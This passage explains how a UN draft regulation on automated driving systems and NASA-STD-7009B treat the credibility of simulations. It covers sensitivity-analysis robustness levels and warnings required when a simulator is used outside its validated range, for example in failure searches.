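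The UN prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The proposal would require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A June 2026 amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance that accompanies the regulation, explaining its requirements and what evidence would meet them. The draft covers the credibility of simulations but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no new obligations. A separate United Nations regulation for driver assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

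### NASA's standard

NASA-STD-7009B is a general standard for models and simulations. It is binding only where a programme's or project's own rules require it, and a programme can adapt it with formal approval. Its 43 requirements use "shall", and its recommendations use "should".

The section on sensitivity contains one requirement, to keep a record of the extent and results of any sensitivity analyses performed. It does not oblige anyone to perform one. A further requirement is to assess the results on six factors, including robustness, which here means how thoroughly the team knows the sensitivities of its results. NASA defines five levels for this factor but sets no minimum:

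| Level | What the team knows about the sensitivity of its results |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | Estimates by analogy with similar problems |
| 2 | Measured for a few parameters (under 20%), no combinations |
| 3 | Measured for many (20–50%), including many of the most influential, and some combinations |
| 4 | Measured for most (over 50%), including most or all of the most influential, and many combinations |

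To reach a level, a team must meet all of its conditions. If a team varied all 16 settings of a driving simulator one at a time, it would learn the effect of each setting but not of any combination, so it would not get past level 2. This strict rule is sensible because small changes in friction and delay caused a collision only when combined.

The European regulation also requires manufacturers to document estimates of numerical errors, while NASA only recommends recording them. But NASA requires a warning on any results from a simulation used outside its permitted uses or the range in which its developers verified and validated it. The warning must state how far the simulation departed from those limits and assess the consequences. This may be the most relevant rule for a failure search, which deliberately pushes a system into extreme states and can easily leave the range in which anyone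 has compared the simulator with reality.
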